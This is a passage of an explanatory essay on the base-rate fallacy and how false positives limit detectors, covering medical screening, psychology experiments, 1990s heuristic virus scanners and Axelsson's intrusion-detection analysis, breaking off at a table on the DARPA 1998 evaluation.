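# The base-rate fallacy and the limit that false positives set on threat detection

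## Why accurate detectors raise mostly false alarms when threats are rare

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of concluding that an alarm is very probably right because the detector is highly accurate, without asking how rare the condition is. If a disease is rare enough, for example, most positive results are wrong even though the test seldom errs, because the small percentage of healthy people who test positive is a bigger group than all of the sick.

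Doctors know this problem from screening for rare diseases. In 1999, Stefan Axelsson, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, described it in computer security. He argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detection system (software that watches computers for signs of a break-in) can achieve. Antivirus vendors ran into this limit when they loosened their scanners to catch viruses that nobody had catalogued yet. Developers of AI language models now face it in the filters that decide which requests a model should answer. The same arithmetic applies in all of these cases.

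### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

One can describe almost any detector as a score plus a threshold. The detector gives each item, such as a blood sample, a file or a message, a score that is higher the more the item resembles the target. The operator picks a threshold, and every item that scores above it sets off an alarm. Targets tend to score high and other items low, but the two groups' scores overlap, so any threshold usually leaves some items on the wrong side.

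That leaves four possible outcomes. A malicious item is a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't. A benign item is a false positive (FP) if the detector flags it and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't. The quantities in the table below are ratios of these counts. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) both give medicine's names for these ratios.

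| Quantity | Meaning | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π | Share of all items that are malicious | (TP + FN) / all items | Prevalence |
| Detection rate, t | Share of malicious items that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | Sensitivity, recall, true-positive rate |
| False-positive rate, f | Share of benign items that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | False alarm rate; 1 − specificity |
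| Precision, p | Share of flagged items that are malicious | TP / (TP + FP) | Positive predictive value; Axelsson's "Bayesian detection rate" |

The detection rate is calculated only from malicious items, and the false-positive rate only from benign ones. Precision is calculated from both, so it is the only one of the three that depends on how many of each there are.

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Axelsson illustrates this in a footnote with a rule that labels everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also flags Santa's reindeer. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything.

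### A 99% accurate test for a disease of 1 in 10,000

Axelsson's introductory example is medical. A test comes back positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease. If a patient tests positive, how likely is it that the patient is ill?

If 100 people in a population of one million are ill, a test that detects 99% of cases flags 99 of them. If the test also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, it produces 9,999 false positives. Of the 10,098 people who test positive, 99 are ill, or just under 1%.

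Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer without the imaginary crowd. It divides the probability of being ill and testing positive by the probability of testing positive at all:

P(ill | positive) = P(ill) · P(positive | ill) / [P(ill) · P(positive | ill) + P(healthy) · P(positive | healthy)]

= 0.0001 · 0.99 / (0.0001 · 0.99 + 0.9999 · 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

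The test is still informative. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 99 (the ratio of the 99% true-positive rate to the 1% false-positive rate), raising them from 1:9,999 to 1:101. The odds remain low because they started so low. A negative result almost rules out illness, since only one of the 989,902 people who test negative is ill.

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) gives a shortcut for cases like this one. When the condition is rare, the detection rate is high and false alarms far outnumber hits, the probability that a patient who tests positive is ill can be approximated by dividing the base rate by the false-positive rate. Here that gives 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1%. The shortcut omits the detection rate because it hardly affects the result. A test that caught every ill person would raise the patient's probability of being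 ill only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 9%.

### The ceiling

The same calculation, run backwards, tells an operator how many false positives a detector can afford. Out of N items, Nπt are malicious and flagged, and N(1−π)f are benign and flagged. Precision is therefore

πt / [πt + (1−π)f].

Suppose the operator wants this to be at least p. Multiplying out gives πt(1−p) ≥ p(1−π)f, and solving for f gives

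f ≤ t · π/(1−π) · (1−p)/p.

The last factor is the number of false alarms the operator will tolerate for each real one, which is one at a precision of 50%, nine at 10%, and a ninth at 90%. When threats are rare, the middle factor nearly equals the base rate. The false-positive rate can therefore be no higher than roughly the base rate times the tolerable number of false alarms per real alarm. The table gives this limit for a perfect detection rate (t = 1), which allows the most false positives. For a detector that catches half of all attacks, the limit is half as high. For comparison, the second column gives the precision of a test that is 99% accurate on both threats and non-threats.

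| Base rate | Precision of a 99% accurate test | Highest f for 10% precision | Highest f for 50% precision | Highest f for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.0011% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0099% | 0.0009% | 0.0001% | 0.000011% |

Since one threshold governs both rates, a ceiling on false positives is also a cap on detection. An artificial example gives a feel for the size of the effect. Let the scores of benign and malicious items follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart that a threshold halfway between them yields the 99% test. If the operator insists that half of all alarms be real, that threshold will do at a base rate of 1 in 100, and the detector catches 99% of attacks. At 1 in 10,000 the operator has to raise the threshold until the detection rate falls to about 81%. At 1 in 1,000,000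 it falls to about 39%. The detector is the same one throughout. (Real scores seldom follow bell curves that far out in the tails, so these percentages should not be taken for a forecast about any actual product.)

### What makes a false-positive rate too high

The derivation assumes a desired precision. In practice, low precision is one of several reasons a false-positive rate can be intolerable, and these reasons scale differently.

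Precision matters because, Axelsson believed, a security officer who mostly sees false alarms will soon ignore all of them, even if there are few enough to investigate every one. In one of his examples, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two real intrusions, a precision of about 2%. He wrote that by then "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

Workload is a separate constraint that depends on volume. If a team can check 200 alarms a day and the detector examines a million items, the false-positive rate cannot exceed about 0.02%, however rare or common attacks are. A detector can meet either constraint and fail the other. With one attack per million items, the team can handle its 200 alarms, but 199 of them are false. With one attack per hundred items, a false-positive rate of 1% gives a reasonable precision of about 50% but produces about 20,000 alarms, far more than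 the team can check.

Then there are the people whom the detector wrongly flags. What they suffer depends on the false-positive rate, on how often the detector checks them and on what follows from a flag; the base rate does not enter into it. A person whose messages pass through a filter 50 times a day, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, will run into a false alarm about once every twenty days if the errors fall evenly. That may be a nuisance or something much worse. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* recounts how Welsh police pointed facial-recognition cameras at about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff in 2017. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible persons of interest, and 2,297 of those matches were false. That is a precision of 7%, from a system that wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the faces it scanned, and the case led to a long legal fight. The same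 article observes that most fire alarms are false too, and people put up with them because leaving a building for ten minutes costs little next to burning in it. (Later researchers folded such costs into the choice of threshold itself.)

### Why the usual measures hide the problem

A vendor who advertises "99% accuracy" may mean the two rates in the medical example. Neither depends on the base rate, since each is calculated within one group only. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* illustrates this with a prostate-cancer test on 2,162 men, 499 of whom had clinically significant cancer. If only 10 of them had it, there would be no reason to expect the test to catch a different share of the ill men, but a positive result would be much less likely to indicate cancer. In practice, the rates may change when a detector is used on a new population, because that population may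 contain different kinds of benign items, not just fewer malicious ones.

Accuracy can also mean the share of all verdicts that are correct, which is πt + (1−π)(1−f). For the 99% test, this is 99% at every base rate. When threats are rare, benign items dominate the sum, so a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000.

The area under the ROC curve, a common single-number measure of detectors, does not depend on the base rate, for a similar reason. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The two items are drawn from separate groups, so the sizes of the groups make no difference. The bell-curve detector above has an area of 0.9995 out of a possible 1 both at the base rate where it can catch 99% of attacks with usable precision and at the one where it can catch only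 39%. The area also averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a wanted precision of 50%, only false-positive rates below 0.01% are usable, and that range can contribute at most 0.0001 to the area. Two detectors with the same area can therefore perform very differently in that range.

Whiting and colleagues consider predictive values more useful for decisions than the area under the curve. In one study they reviewed, 76% of health professionals could define sensitivity and 61% could define positive predictive value (the medical term for precision), which may help explain why people prefer to quote other figures.

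### How people judge base rates

The fallacy's name comes from psychology, largely from experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) describes one in which 114 graduate students of psychology read a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and rather unsociable young man, and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. A second group of 65 people ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled their typical student, and a third group of 69 estimated how many graduate students each field had. The likelihood rankings correlated almost perfectly with resemblance (0.97) and negatively with the estimated sizes of the fields (−0.65). Over 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, which by the third group's estimates had nearly three times as many students.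 They thought so even though the sketch was supposedly based on a kind of personality test that they said they had little faith in.

In a second experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told subjects the base rate. They told 85 people that a psychologist's file described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions and judged the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for any description should differ between the groups by a factor of 5.44, so if the first group answers 50%, the second should answer about 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%. When subjects got no description, they answered 30% and 70%, the correct probabilities. When they read a deliberately uninformative description, of a well-liked man of high ability, both groups answered 50%. People used the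 base rate when they had nothing else to go on, but largely ignored it once they had read a description of the individual, even a worthless one.

In a small 1978 study, Casscells and colleagues asked doctors and students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. They had to estimate the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease. If the test detects every case, testing 1,000 people produces one true positive and about 50 false positives, so the chance is about 2%. Fewer than a fifth got it right, and the most common answer was 95%. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues, who asked a new sample the same question in 2014, summarise the original result by saying that a majority overestimated the chance.

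In a much larger trial, *Does prevalence matter to physicians in estimating post-test probability of disease?*, Agoritsas, Courvoisier and colleagues (2011) described a 99% accurate test, just like Axelsson's, to 1,361 physicians. They randomly assigned the physicians to groups that were told a prevalence between 1% and 95%, or told nothing about prevalence. In every group, between 67% and 82% chose the answer "95–99.9%", which is correct only when a quarter of the population is ill. Physicians given no prevalence answered much like the rest, although they could not have calculated the answer. After allowing for lucky guesses, the researchers estimated that about 9% knew how to do the calculation.

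Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought people get such problems wrong partly because the figures are given as percentages. They gave 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, 15 problems in different formats. In the percentage version of a problem about breast-cancer screening, 1% of women have cancer, and 80% of those women test positive, as do 9.6% of the others. In the count version, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the 990 others. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%. With counts, the students reasoned correctly in 46% to 50% of their answers, depending on how much of the data the problem spelled out, compared with 16% to 28% with percentages. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the written working were right. Counts need fewer steps, and they already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember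 to add it.

People plainly do better when a problem is stated in counts instead of probabilities, but most still get the answer wrong, and how much counts help is still somewhat disputed. Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, restated a well-known problem in counts and got correct answers from 76% of their subjects, which looks like the high end. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs that found 24% correct with counts and 4% with probabilities. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 trial with 329 students of medicine and psychology, found 36% correct with counts.

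### The fallacy and the ceiling

People can learn to avoid the error of judgement that the psychologists studied, but the ceiling on the false-positive rate applies even to someone who makes no error. An analyst who runs a detector with the medical test's figures may correctly calculate that 1 alarm in 102 is real. She still has to open about 102 alarms for every attack she finds, or leave some unopened and accept that attacks will get past her. Reducing that burden requires changing one of the quantities in the inequality, which better training does not do.

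Doctors routinely raise the base rate by testing mostly people who already have symptoms. The disease is far more common among these people than in the general population, as Scientific American explains. If 1 in 10 patients with the disease's typical rash and fever has the disease, a positive result from the same 99% accurate test is correct about 92% of the time.

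## How virus scanners began to flag unknown malware in the 1990s

A doctor can wait for symptoms before testing a patient, but a virus scanner checks every program on the computer, and nearly all of them are clean. Early scanners worked despite this low base rate because their main method, signature scanning, raised very few false alarms. False alarms became a problem when vendors added methods for catching viruses that nobody had seen before.

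### Signatures

A signature is a sequence of bytes that occurs in a particular virus and is unlikely to occur anywhere else. *Method and apparatus for detecting a presence of a computer virus*, an IBM patent first filed in May 1994, describes the usual procedure at the time. When a new virus appeared, an expert analysed it and chose a signature. The vendor sent the signature to its customers, whose scanners then searched their programs for it.

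False matches were rare because a given 16-byte sequence is very unlikely to appear by chance. There are 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such sequences. If programs consisted of random bytes, the chance of finding a given one somewhere in 100 megabytes of them would be about 3 in 10³¹, so a scanner could search for thousands of sequences with practically no risk of a false match. Actual programs are not random, and many share the same stock routines, so it took an expert to choose the sequence. *Heuristic Analysis*, by the antivirus researchers Harley and Lee, explains that scanners reduced the risk further by searching only the part of a file where the virus would be.

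With a false-positive rate that close to zero, an alarm was believable however rare viruses were. But a signature detects only a virus that somebody has already analysed, or a close relative of it. According to the IBM patent, several months could pass before a substantial fraction of customers had received an update. In April 1994 the trade magazine Virus Bulletin called the scanner makers' approach "purely reactive". In *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses*, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1995) estimated that more than three new viruses appeared each day and thought the industry was barely keeping pace.

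Polymorphic viruses made signature scanning harder because they encrypt themselves differently in each copy, so the copies may have no usable sequence of bytes in common. Vendors could catch some of these viruses by letting some bytes in a signature vary. Harley and Lee write that several scanners disappeared because their makers had no better technique for detecting the more complex ones.

### How a heuristic scanner scores a program

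An experienced researcher can often guess at a glance whether a program is infected. Virus Bulletin (1994) described heuristic scanning as an attempt to automate that judgment. The scanner starts by inspecting the program's instructions without running them. It looks for things that viruses do and most programs don't, such as staying in memory unasked or writing to other program files. The magazine's simplest example is a program whose first two instructions format the hard disk. Ordinary housekeeping code, such as code that reads command-line options or clears the screen, is evidence against infection because viruses rarely contain it.

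Inspecting a compressed or encrypted program reveals little. For common compression formats, vendors built the decompression routine into the scanner. Encryption has no standard format, so the scanner checks the start of the file for a loop that rewrites another part of memory. If it finds one, it simulates the loop and inspects the decrypted result. Harley and Lee call the analysis active, rather than passive, when the scanner traces the program's code inside an emulator, a software imitation of a computer in which the program can do no harm.

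Each suspicious feature is worth a number of points. The scanner adds them up and flags the program if the total reaches a threshold. Harley and Lee reserve the word "heuristic" for methods that use such a score. (The usage isn't settled: Harley (2015), in *Hype heuristics, signatures and the death of AV (again)*, counts even the plainest signature as a heuristic.)

### A toy example

The features, points and programs below are invented, and a real scanner used many more of them.

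| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Looks for other program files and writes to them | 4 |
| Alters the beginning of a program, then restarts it | 3 |
| Intercepts the loading of other programs | 3 |
| Writes to the disk without going through the operating system | 3 |
| Stays in memory after it has finished | 2 |
| Decrypts or unpacks its own code | 1 |
| Reads command-line options or lays out the screen | −2 |

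Five programs then score as follows.

| Program | Points | Total | Flagged at 10 | Flagged at 7 | Flagged at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus A | Writes to programs 4, restarts program 3, intercepts loading 3, stays in memory 2 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virus B (encrypted) | Decrypts itself 1; in the emulator, writes to programs 4, restarts program 3 | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disk-repair tool | Direct disk writes 3, intercepts loading 3, stays in memory 2, options −2 | 6 | No | No | Yes |
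| Virus C | Direct disk writes 3, stays in memory 2 | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Compressed game | Unpacks itself 1; in the emulator, screen layout −2 | −1 | No | No | No |

With a threshold of 10, the scanner catches only virus A. Lowering the threshold to 7 adds virus B without a false positive. This depends on the emulator, without which virus B would score 1, the same as the game. Lowering the threshold to 5 adds virus C but also flags the disk-repair tool, which writes directly to the disk to make repairs. No threshold catches virus C without flagging the tool, because the tool scores higher.

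Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 catches one more virus, C, but also wrongly flags one clean tool. If a company has 1,000 computers, with the tool on 200 of them and virus C on one, the change produces 201 extra alarms, of which one is real. A clean program that sets off the alarm on one machine will do so on every machine that has it, so a false-positive rate counted over distinct programs can be a poor guide to the number of alarms people see.

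Better features can separate some of these pairs, but not all. Harley and Lee give the example of a program that reformats a disk. The user may want the disk reformatted, or may have run the program believing it would play a film. The instructions can be identical in both cases, which leaves no difference in the code for a feature to detect.

### Four scanners in 1994

For its June 1994 article, Virus Bulletin tested the heuristics of four scanners. The testers switched off everything that depended on knowledge of specific viruses and ran each scanner on three collections of infected files: viruses then in circulation ("in the wild"), a standard set, and polymorphic viruses. They also ran the scanners on 100 megabytes of clean programs. Some of these had been sent to the magazine as suspected viruses and had proved harmless, so the clean set was probably a harder test than an ordinary hard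 disk would be.

| Scanner | In the wild (of 109) | Standard (of 229) | Polymorphic (of 750) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prot | 49 | 103 | 39 | 0 |
| Central Point Anti-Virus | 64 | 142 | about 550 | 1 |
| AVP | 87 (of 107) | 173 | 577 | 3 |
| ThunderBYTE, default setting | 73 | 149 | 594 | 0 |
| ThunderBYTE, high setting | 98 | 211 | 719 | 38 |

ThunderBYTE let users choose between two sensitivities. The high setting required fewer suspicious features to flag a file, so the last two rows show one detector at two thresholds. On the standard set, the high setting raised the detection rate from 65% to 92% and the number of false positives from zero to 38.

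On the standard set and the clean files alone, the high setting gave 211 correct alarms and 38 false ones, a precision of 85%. Precision was that high largely because the testers supplied 229 infected files. On an office computer with no virus, every alarm from the same setting would be false. The magazine judged the high setting "probably unusable" for the average user, who had no practical way to find out whether a suspicious file was infected.

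The reviewer called AVP's three false positives in the whole clean collection "an unacceptably high result", and said even Central Point's single one might be too many for a company with thousands of machines. F-Prot's developers had already made their heuristics less sensitive as they came to see false positives as at least as serious as missed viruses. F-Prot raised no false alarms in the test, but it caught only 45% of the standard set and 5% of the polymorphic one. The magazine conceded that its sample of files was far too small to be representative, and it set no general limit on false positives because the acceptable error would differ between organisations.

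Some products listed the reasons for an alarm to help the user judge it. For one infected file, F-Prot displayed three suspicious features and a request to contact the company, which could check whether this was a known false alarm. ThunderBYTE listed nine features for the same file, with a short explanation of each. Such a list is useful to someone who knows why a program might "trap the loading of software", but Harley and Lee thought most customers would rather have the scanner make the diagnosis.

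A false alarm could cost as much as an infection because people responded to it in the same way. Virus Bulletin (1996) described a case at a firm it called Wacky Widgets, where a scanner wrongly reported a virus on six of a department's computers. Staff took machines off the network, checked all of them and waited days for an answer. The article put the loss at 276 working hours, or $23,460 at $85 an hour, including 244 hours spent waiting for the network to come back. This estimate is somewhat high because people can still do some work without a network, so some of those hours may not have been lost. In 1994 IBM had estimated the cost of fighting viruses at $300 per computer, or $7,500 for a site of that size.

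According to the same article, reviewers compared products on collections of viruses, which gave vendors little reason to reduce false alarms. But Virus Bulletin also tested products on a set of clean files, "as always", in its comparative review of January 1997.

Many vendors left their most sensitive heuristics off by default, partly to avoid false alarms and partly because heuristics slowed the scan. Harley and Lee, writing in the following decade, report that some vendors recommended the sensitive setting only where new malware was most likely to turn up, such as the gateway that receives a company's email. Doctors reduce false positives in the same way, by using a test where the base rate is higher. However, any malware that gets past the gateway is then checked by a less sensitive scanner on the desktop.

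### IBM's neural network for boot sectors

Researchers at IBM tried to improve the trade-off by having a computer choose the features and the points. They worked only on the boot sector, the 512 bytes on a disk that a PC loads first when it starts. In *Neural networks for computer virus recognition*, Tesauro, Kephart and Sorkin (1996) called this part of the problem relatively tractable, and also important because boot-sector viruses caused nearly 90% of all incidents, though they were only about 5% of known viruses.

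Neural networks often need tens of thousands of examples, and IBM had a few hundred. According to Rao in *The Hot Zone*, one researcher argued at a 1995 conference that this shortage made neural networks unable to detect viruses. IBM dealt with the shortage by keeping its network tiny and using sequences of just three bytes as features.

*Method and apparatus for detecting a presence of a computer virus* describes how the researchers chose the features. They listed every three-byte sequence in the infected boot sectors of the training set and removed those that also occurred in clean ones, which could leave tens of thousands. From these they picked a small set such that every infected sector in training contained at least four of its sequences. The patent reports a version of the network with 51 inputs, one for each feature. The network multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results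 and converted the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 counted as a virus. This is the same method as the points table in the toy example, except that a training algorithm set the weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the errors on known examples.

Removing the sequences found in clean sectors left every clean training example with none of the remaining sequences, so the network could score perfectly in training by flagging any sector that contained even one. Because the sequences were only three bytes long, that rule would eventually flag a legitimate boot sector that contained one by chance.

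The researchers therefore made stand-ins for clean boot sectors by cutting 512-byte pieces out of several thousand ordinary programs. Most pieces contained none of the features, but at least several dozen contained some, and the researchers added these to the training data as examples of clean code. The network then had to learn that one or two features don't indicate a virus. It could learn this without missing many viruses, because every infected sector in the training data had at least four features.

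Several dozen in several thousand is around 1%, so a rule that flags a single feature would have a false-positive rate of about 1% on code of this kind. If features were independent, requiring two would lower the rate to about 0.005%. The actual reduction is smaller because features are not quite independent, since some clean programs resemble viruses in several ways at once.

The training set consisted of 105 infected sectors, 45 clean ones and 97 stand-ins. On examples kept out of training, the network caught 58 of 64 infected sectors, or 91%, and flagged none of the 20 clean ones. The detection rate may be slightly too high, because the researchers split their collection at random and variants of the same virus could end up in both the training and test sets.

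The patent's stated aim was a "very low" false-positive rate, and Tesauro and his colleagues wrote in their paper of conforming to user expectations. A test on 20 clean sectors cannot show that a detector meets such a standard, because one that wrongly flags 14% of clean sectors would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean sectors with no false alarms.

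Better evidence came after IBM shipped the network to millions of PCs as part of its antivirus product. Steve White, a senior manager at IBM's research centre, told Rao that it had since found about half a dozen previously unknown boot viruses and raised only three false positives, all on security programs whose code had much in common with viruses. That would be a precision of about two thirds. If the network ran on three million machines, three false alarms would amount to a false-positive rate of 0.0001%. These are IBM's own figures, though, and White seems to have counted distinct viruses and programs, not machines, and only those that IBM learned of. Nobody could count the new viruses that the network missed. Even with generous allowance for these limitations, the false-positive rate was far lower than the 20 test sectors could have shown.

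Ordinary Windows programs were harder to classify than boot sectors. *Automatically Generated Win32 Heuristic Virus Detection* (2000) reports that IBM's technique produced individual networks with too many false positives to release, so several networks were trained and made to vote. If three networks each wrongly flagged 1% of clean files, and their errors were independent, all three would flag only one clean file in a million. If each network also independently detected 90% of viruses, all three would flag about 73% of them. In practice, networks trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring them to agree prevents fewer false alarms but also misses fewer viruses than these figures suggest. The paper claims that voting could make the risk of false positives arbitrarily low, with only a slight increase in missed viruses.

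## Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection, 1999 and 2000

An intrusion detection system examines what people and programs do on a computer or network, whereas a virus scanner examines files. The detection system raises an alarm when the activity looks like a break-in or like an insider abusing legitimate access. It usually reads network traffic or the audit log, where the operating system records actions such as logins. By 1999, researchers had been working on such systems for nearly twenty years.

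Intrusion detection systems used two main methods. Signature detection looks for known attacks, as virus scanners do. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user, program or machine and flags departures from it. Denning hypothesised in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) that break-ins would show up as abnormal patterns in the audit records. Anomaly detection can in principle catch new attacks, but it can also flag harmless behaviour that happens to be unusual.

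The crudest signature systems counted suspicious words. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues built one for comparison in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), using 30 keywords typical of existing products, such as "passwd" and "permission denied". The more keywords a network session contained, the higher it scored. Honest users also run into "permission denied", and at 500 false alarms a day the system caught fewer than 30% of the attacks in which someone with an ordinary account takes full control of a machine. In another test, a keyword system developed by the government caught about 5% of some 30 attacks, at more than 3,000 false alarms a day.

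Such figures were rare. Most researchers had tested a single system on a few attacks and little ordinary traffic, so their results gave some indication of the detection rate but almost none of the false alarm rate. Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues observed in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* that the marketing literature available to buyers also rarely explained how well a system found intruders or how much work it took to run.

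Axelsson asked how low the false-positive rate would have to be for an intrusion detection system to be useful. He presented his answer at a conference in 1999. The expanded journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, appeared in August 2000 and added research on human operators and a comparison with published tests.

### The imaginary installation

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of UNIX workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. With logging detailed enough for "C2", a level in the US Defense Department's security criteria, the site might produce 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed that intruders make one or two attempts a day and that an average attempt leaves traces in ten records. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

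With two attempts a day, the base rate is

π = (2 × 10) / 1,000,000 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

Axelsson also grouped the records into "events" of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The base rate is unchanged, and if the detector judges each event once, the number of alarms a day is easy to calculate.

Axelsson had measured only one of these figures, the ten records, which he took from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in the logs of SunOS, a version of UNIX. He conceded that figures for attempted intrusions were hard to get and called his own "not unreasonable". In 1999 he wrote that he had based his figures on an early presentation of the evaluation by Lippmann and colleagues. The organisers of that evaluation launched the attacks themselves on a simulated network, so they chose the attack frequency, and it isn't evidence of how often real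 intruders attack.

### Precision and alarms per day

Putting this base rate into the formula for precision gives

p = 0.00002 t / (0.00002 t + 0.99998 f).

The table shows this calculation for a perfect detector, which raises two real alarms a day, and for one that catches 70% of intrusions, which raises an average of 1.4 real alarms a day.

| False-positive rate, f | False alarms a day | Precision if t = 1 | Precision if t = 0.7 |
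|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Axelsson singled out two of these false-alarm rates, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion raises two real alarms and one false one a day, a precision of two thirds, which he gives as 66% (misprinted as "0.66%" in the conference paper). With a more realistic detection rate of 0.7, precision is 58%. A rate of 1 in 1,000 gives the 100 false alarms a day in his example.

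The bottom row uses the same false-positive rate as the 99% accurate medical test, where a positive result multiplied the odds by 99. Here the odds of an intrusion start at 1 to 49,999, so an alarm must multiply them by about 50,000 to have an even chance of being right.

As with the medical test, the detection rate has little effect on precision. A detector with a 70% detection rate already finds an average of 1.4 of the day's two intrusions, so raising that rate to 100% can increase precision by a factor of 1.43 at most. Cutting the detector's false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises precision from 1.4% to 58%.

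This holds only for detectors that already catch most intrusions. Axelsson's graph also includes a detection rate of 0.1, which gives a precision of 17% at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Catching more intrusions would raise that precision considerably.

### When there is no alarm

Intrusions are so rare that an event the detector doesn't flag is almost certainly harmless, at nearly any detection rate. With a detection rate of 0.7, the probability that an unflagged event is an intrusion is about 0.3 × 0.00002, or 6 in a million. Axelsson called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse."

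The officer can safely ignore any particular unflagged event, mainly because intrusions are rare. Even with the detector switched off, the probability that a given event was an intrusion would be only 20 in a million. But small probabilities add up over many events. At two attempts a day, the 70% detector misses 0.6 a day, or about four a week, so a quiet week doesn't prove that nobody got in.

### How many false alarms an officer will tolerate

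The arithmetic gives the precision at each false-positive rate but doesn't say which precision is good enough. If the officer could handle 100 false alarms a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would do. Axelsson thought it would not do, because he expected the officer to stop heeding the alarms. He put the limit at about half. (He calls this a "50% false alarm rate", although elsewhere in the paper "false alarm rate" means the share of benign events that the detector flags. Here he means that half of the alarms are false, so precision is 50%.)

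In 1999 Axelsson presented this as his own belief. For the journal version he looked for evidence but found no experiments on intrusion detection, so he turned to research on process automation and plant control in places such as nuclear power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He cited works by Rasmussen, Wickens, Nygren and Deatherage. He concluded that 50% was "a very conservative estimate", since most operators would have lost all faith in the device by then. He thought people outside the military would most likely ignore the system completely.

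This is fairly weak support for a specific number. Axelsson gives no figures from the four works. Judging by their titles, Rasmussen's and Wickens's are general books on how people work with machines, and Deatherage's is a chapter on sensory signals in a guide for equipment designers. A control-room operator may also have to respond to an alarm immediately, whereas a security officer can often look through a log first, so they may tolerate different shares of false alarms. Axelsson wrote that the question clearly needed more research.

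Axelsson also cited a US Marine Corps sabotage manual from the 1940s that advised intruders to get past electronic alarms during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms will be lax if one goes off. The advice suggests that people noticed the effect long before computers and that attackers can exploit it, but it doesn't help to locate the limit.

Lippmann and colleagues set a looser standard, measured in false alarms per day. They thought one administrator could easily handle one a day, and they marked the region below ten a day, with more than half of the attacks detected, as the best performance. Hundreds a day would make a system almost unusable, because dismissing them would take hours and nobody could believe the alarms. At Axelsson's installation, ten false alarms a day corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times his limit. Precision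 would then be 12% to 17%, and the arithmetic can't determine whether his standard or theirs is right.

### The DARPA evaluation

In the journal version, Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement, a detection rate of 0.7 at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. He marked this point on a ROC plot and drew straight lines from it to the corners that represent flagging nothing and flagging everything. A detector that met the requirement could reach any point on these lines by randomly overriding some of its decisions. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to pass on each alarm would halve both rates. A detector below the lines therefore performs worse than the required detector with some of its decisions randomly overridden.

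The largest test was the 1998 evaluation that Lippmann and colleagues ran at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. They built a network that imitated traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and other users sending email, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. Six research groups received seven weeks of training data with the attacks labelled. They then ran their systems on two weeks of unlabelled data, which contained 120 attacks over ten working days and about 66,000 normal sessions a day.

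Three systems looked for every category of attack. In the table, the false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by 66,000. The second-to-last column gives precision at the test's own frequency of attacks, counting each attack as one item, and the last column gives it at Axelsson's base rate.

| System | Detection rate | False alarms a day | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 2 in 100,000 |
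|---|---|---|---|---|---|
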